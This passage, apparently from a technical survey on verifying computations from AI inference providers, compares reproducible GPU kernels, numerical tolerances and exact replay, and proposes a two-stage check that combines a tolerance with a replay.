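| Detent | mainly H100 | bf16 | 4–17% more time per token |
| Rounding logs | A40, Titan Xp, RTX 2080 Ti | fp64 rounded to fp32 | 20–40% more time for the provider, 30–70% for the auditor |
| Hawkeye | A100, L40S and H100 generations | fp16, bf16, fp8 | none for the provider, slow for the auditor |
| Yang and colleagues' kernels | H100, GB200, GB300 | fp16, bf16, fp8 | single matrix products run at 50–100% of cuBLAS's speed on a GB300 |

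The small slowdowns of EigenAI and Detent apply only when everyone uses the same type of GPU. RepOps and ReproFuse produce identical results across GPU types but do not use tensor cores. These limits are the main argument for a tolerance. TAO accepts results from different GPU types with almost no slowdown in fp32, and a rule allowing only one GPU type would have excluded many of Prime Intellect's contributors.

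Exact agreement also requires everyone to use the same software stack. Even a driver update can change the output bits, because the driver may compile some of the code when a program starts. Faster kernels can also break agreement. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published kernels from systems in which AI agents write GPU code and found that 19 were not batch-invariant. Some fp8 services calculate a scaling factor from the whole batch, so they would have to change that method to make a request's result reproducible. For text-to-image models, no evaluated fix is known, according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026).

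Llama-3.2's chat template inserts the current date, so even the prompt can differ unnoticed when a test runs past midnight, and a tolerance would not have helped here either. Cooper and colleagues saw up to 37.6% of prompts diverge for this reason alone in such tests.

Exact agreement is better for a company with uniform machines, or when one word can decide a large payment. It also suits long training runs, where small permitted deviations could add up. A tolerance is more practical when contributors bring their own hardware, or when a verifier wants to audit a service that has not changed its kernels.

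### A tolerance first, then an exact replay

A verifier can use a tolerance to decide which answers to replay exactly. Because a failed first check leads only to a replay, the verifier can set the tolerance tight enough to flag some honest answers. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are dishonest, and the first check flags 9 of them along with 5% of the honest ones. The verifier then replays about 509 answers exactly, which clears the roughly 500 honest ones. The first check can run on any calibrated GPU, and only the replay needs the provider's configuration.

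The provider must still run every job reproducibly, because it does not know which ones the verifier will replay. The first check would miss cheats that cause only small errors, so the verifier should replay some randomly chosen answers as well.

A dispute game could also combine the methods by using tolerances to find the disputed operator, as in TAO, and then emulating the provider's chip to compute the exact output from the agreed input. An honest provider would then not need well-chosen thresholds to pass the final check. For now this could work only for matrix products, and the provider would have to commit to the kernel it used as well as the GPU type.
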